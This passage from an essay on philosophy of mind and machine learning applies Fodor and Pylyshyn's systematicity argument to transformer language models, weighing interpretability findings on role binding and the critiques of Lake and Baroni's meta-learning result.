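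The tensor product representation of "cats chase dogs" fails this test because a network that holds the sum contains neither the matrix for cats as subject nor the one for dogs as object. Aydede (1997), in *Language of Thought*, reports that Fodor and McLaughlin were willing to say such vectors have constituents "in an extended sense". Their main objection was that a part that is not there cannot affect anything, so no operation can be sensitive to it. Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, also rejected a later version of Smolensky's solution.

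The philosopher Tim van Gelder distinguished two kinds of compositionality in 1990. In the concatenative kind, the whole contains its parts, as a written sentence contains its words. The functional kind requires only reliable procedures for building the whole from its parts and getting them back. Tensor products are compositional in the functional sense, because multiplying and adding builds the vector and unbinding recovers each filler. Van Gelder concluded that a network could have compositional representations without being classical.

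Aydede disagrees with both sides. Fodor and Pylyshyn's two conditions do not specify how a system stores the parts, so Aydede treats that as a detail of implementation. A network that met both conditions would have a language of thought, meaning mental representations with classical structure, even if nobody could find the parts side by side. *Systematicity redux* argues that a network theory is inadequate if it cannot explain systematicity, and is not an alternative to the language of thought if it explains systematicity by implementing one.

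The same discovery could therefore count as a victory for either side, depending on the definition of "classical". It is more useful to ask four separate questions about a network:

- Are the parts present whenever the whole is?
- Do the parts have their own effects?
- Do operations depend on how the parts fit together?
- Does the architecture guarantee that a network that can represent *aRb* can also represent *bRa*?

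### The findings against the four criteria

| Finding | Parts present | Parts have effects | Sensitive to structure | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding in a prompt | Yes for words, less clearly for the links between them | Yes | Yes, but less reliably in long lists | No |
| Function vectors | For some combinations | Yes | Not if the vectors are simply added | No |
| Fitted tensor products | Only as terms in a sum | Yes | Yes, in the sentence tasks | No |

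**Presence.** Transformers come closer to meeting Fodor and McLaughlin's condition than the networks the two had in mind, because each token has its own vector, like a symbol on a tape. The link between two words, such as "Ann" and "pie", is less like a symbol because it consists of matching marks inside vectors that also hold other information. GPT-OSS also spreads information about a word's role over later tokens. So the words roughly meet the condition, but their roles are present only in the extended sense.

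The evidence about the effects of constituents is the strongest, and it counts against the claim that a part that is not tokened cannot affect anything. When McCoy and colleagues edited role-filler pairs in GPT-OSS, about 90% of the edits changed the output as predicted. A strict classicist could reply that the network responds only to the total, which can be split in endless ways, just as 7 is both 3 + 4 and 1 + 6. But an arbitrary split would not predict the effects of edits, and corrections calculated for a different sentence structure usually failed.

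The remaining disagreement is about the meaning of "cause". These parts are causes if it is enough that changing one alone changes the outcome in a regular way, but not if a cause must be a separate physical item. No experiment on a sum of vectors could show that they meet the second definition.

GPT-OSS used grammatical roles to make sentences passive, which is the kind of structure-sensitive operation that Fodor and Pylyshyn's second condition describes. Swapping binding IDs also changed who had what without changing the people or the things. But a sum of function vectors does not record the order of the functions, just as a sum of word vectors cannot distinguish *aRb* from *bRa*. In off-by-one addition, the order comes from the network's layout, whereas a classical operation would read it from the representation.

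Fodor and Pylyshyn also expect a part to contribute roughly the same meaning wherever it occurs, as "brown" does in "brown cow" but "bucket" does not in "kicked the bucket". Binding IDs meet this standard fairly well, since the differences between them estimated from sentences about fruit still worked in sentences about countries. Function vectors do worse because they vary with the format of the question.

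Inference should be systematic too. A mind that can infer P from "P and Q and R" should also be able to infer it from "P and Q". The standard transformer that Zhang and colleagues trained on made-up facts was not systematic in this way. It could recall every fact directly but could use only some of them as the second step in a chain, although all the questions had the same form.

Fodor and Pylyshyn anticipated that a network could appear to have roles if it had one feature for "John as agent" and another for "John as patient", even if these had no more in common than either has with "has a handle". McCoy and colleagues ruled this out for most of their networks by testing role-filler pairs that they had withheld from the fit, though the networks had seen those pairs in training.

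McCoy and colleagues use word2vec, an early system that learns one vector per word, to show why regular vectors for familiar combinations do not guarantee success on new ones. In word2vec, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen". But word2vec is only a lookup table of learned vectors, so if "queen" had never appeared in the training text, training would not have moved its vector to the right place.

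None of the findings meets the fourth criterion, an architectural guarantee, but that criterion is not one of the two conditions that define a classical system. A conventional computer's architecture provides no such guarantee either, since the computer can run a lookup table. The guarantee matters for explaining why all human minds are systematic, but a particular trained network can have constituents even if another network of the same design has none.

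### Symbols in the mechanism or in the task

McCoy and colleagues defend limitivism, Smolensky's view that neural networks approach symbol systems in some limit but match them only approximately. This differs from eliminativism, which holds that theories of the mind can do without symbols, and from Fodor and Pylyshyn's view that a successful network must implement a symbol system exactly. As evidence, they point out that their edits worked often but not always, and that decoders recovered more from the fitted vectors than from the networks' real ones.

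Both observations have other explanations. An edit can fail because the researchers chose slightly wrong roles, even if the network's own structure is exact. The fitted vectors may also restore information that the real ones have lost. McCoy and colleagues leave open whether the limit involves more training, larger networks or less noise. Choosing one would make the theory easier to test. For example, if the limit involves larger networks, edits should fail less often in larger models trained on the same data.

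Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) argue in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that symbols can describe the problem a system solves (what the vision scientist David Marr called the computational level) without being among the representations and steps it uses to solve it (the algorithmic level). A grammar may be the best description of what a speaker has to learn, even if neither the speaker nor a language model represents a grammar internally. Networks learn from language, mathematics and computer code, all of which symbolic systems produce, so it is unsurprising that symbols describe what the networks do.

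The best support for this position is that networks now show the behaviour that once served as evidence for symbols in the mind. In one study, about 67% of the sentences GPT-2 generated had a syntactic structure found in no training sentence. People are also less systematic than the classical picture suggests. Their knowledge of the world interferes with their judgements about whether an argument is logically valid, as it does in language models.

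This weakens the inference from behaviour to symbols, but it does not show that networks lack symbols at the algorithmic level. Griffiths and colleagues accept that evidence from inside networks could support a symbolic account of how they work, and the edits to GPT-OSS are such evidence. The two papers, which share R. Thomas McCoy as an author, take compatible positions, because a grammar can describe the task while the mechanism contains an approximate version of the same structure.

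### A network trained to be systematic

In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni reported that they had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge with a method called meta-learning for compositionality. They trained a standard transformer on many small artificial languages. Each language has four words for coloured discs and three words for operations, such as repeating a colour three times. The model reads some phrases with their translations into discs, then translates a new phrase without changing its parameters. One colour word appears only by itself in the examples, so the model has to apply the operations to it without having seen that done. Tang and colleagues' circuit, which matches colours by their positions, solves a closely related task.

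Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the version of the model that Lake and Baroni had described as perfectly systematic. They gave it 100 new phrases built from the same three operations and tried each with every assignment of words to meanings. The model translated 51 phrases correctly under every assignment and 25 under none. For the other 24, its success depended on the assignment, which should make no difference.

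One of the phrases amounts to "red surround blue after blue thrice". "Red surround blue" gives red, blue, red, and "blue thrice" gives three blue discs. "After" puts the second group first, so the answer is blue, blue, blue, red, blue, red. The model got phrases of this form right 46% of the time, or 64% when the examples came in random order. Accepting another way of grouping the words raises these figures to 70% and 86%. Lake and Baroni's model had succeeded on the same pattern with a single colour throughout, which is a much easier test because the colours cannot be in the wrong order.

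Other errors show how closely the model depends on its training:

- With the examples in their original order, accuracy on this phrase was 62% when the colour that appeared only by itself was green, but 16% when it was yellow.
- In training, every operation produced between two and eight discs. The model could learn a new word for repeating a colour within that range, but not for repeating it nine times or leaving it as a single disc. It could not even copy such answers when they were already in the prompt.
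- When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a model without operations of length four, it could not reliably learn to repeat a colour four times, although it had practised with shorter and longer operations.

*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (Woydt, Wüst and colleagues, 2025) raises a further doubt about the original success. Ignoring the words' names, 179 of the 200 validation languages had a combination of operations that had already occurred in training. The model could have done well partly by recognising a familiar set of operations and working out which word stood for which operation.

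Neither critique compared the model with people on the new phrases, though Goodale and Mascarenhas expect that people would do much better. The errors also come from a small model with narrow training. Goodale and Mascarenhas mention that GPT-4 scored 58% on Lake and Baroni's task, but GPT-4 dates from 2023, so its score is little evidence about current models.

The main objection to Lake and Baroni's result would stand even if their model made no mistakes. They measured behaviour, and a perfect score would not explain why systematicity has to hold.

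### Whether training can explain systematicity

Experiments that vary the training data seem to support this objection. Li and Webb found that transformers of a single design learned abstract roles from varied data but often relied on particular tokens when the data were narrow. Since the architecture allows both outcomes, it cannot by itself explain why people always learn abstract roles.

Classical architectures have a similar gap. Goodale and Mascarenhas acknowledge that a symbolic system could allow *a* only in first place and *b* only in second. It would represent *aRb* but not *bRa* and still have parts and rules. They reply that such a system needs an extra restriction, so symbolic systems are systematic by default. *Fodor and Pylyshyn on connectionism* goes further by rejecting the original argument as an invalid inference to the best explanation.

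If the classical explanation depends on a preference for simpler rules, a theory of learning can rely on a similar one. On such a theory, a certain kind of network, given speech in which most words occur in many roles, would nearly always learn roles that work for any word. There would then be no punctate speakers, because no child hears "John" only as a subject. Dependence on training data does not defeat this explanation, because the theory predicts that the network will be systematic if the data are varied enough and will fail in predictable ways otherwise.

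The theory still has to explain how children learn. Fodor and Pylyshyn cite evidence from the psychologist Steven Pinker that children never go through a stage in which noun phrases have one structure as subjects and another as objects. Networks often go through unsystematic stages. For example, Wu and colleagues' transformer relied on the first lines of a program before it learned to follow variables. Children also learn from far less language. Griffiths and colleagues estimate that children hear roughly 10 to 100 million words, while large language models train on trillions of tokens. Models trained on only as much language as a child hears have much weaker linguistic abilities.

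Explaining systematicity by training may also be circular, because language models learn from text by people who were already systematic. Training may then explain how systematicity passes from one mind to another, but not how it began. Children also learn from systematic speakers, so this circularity doesn't undermine an explanation of how an individual becomes systematic. It would matter more if animals without language were systematic, and Fodor and Pylyshyn were "prepared to bet" that they are. They expected that an animal that can learn to choose a picture of a square larger than a triangle can also learn to choose a picture of a triangle larger than a square.

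A direct test would train many networks on different samples of the speech children hear, keeping some nouns out of the object position. If learning explains systematicity, nearly all the networks should handle those nouns as objects from early in training. Replacing the internal representation of a familiar object with that of a withheld noun should also change the network's interpretation of the sentence to match. If success varies widely across samples, explaining systematicity will require something the training data do not supply, such as a built-in preference for general roles.
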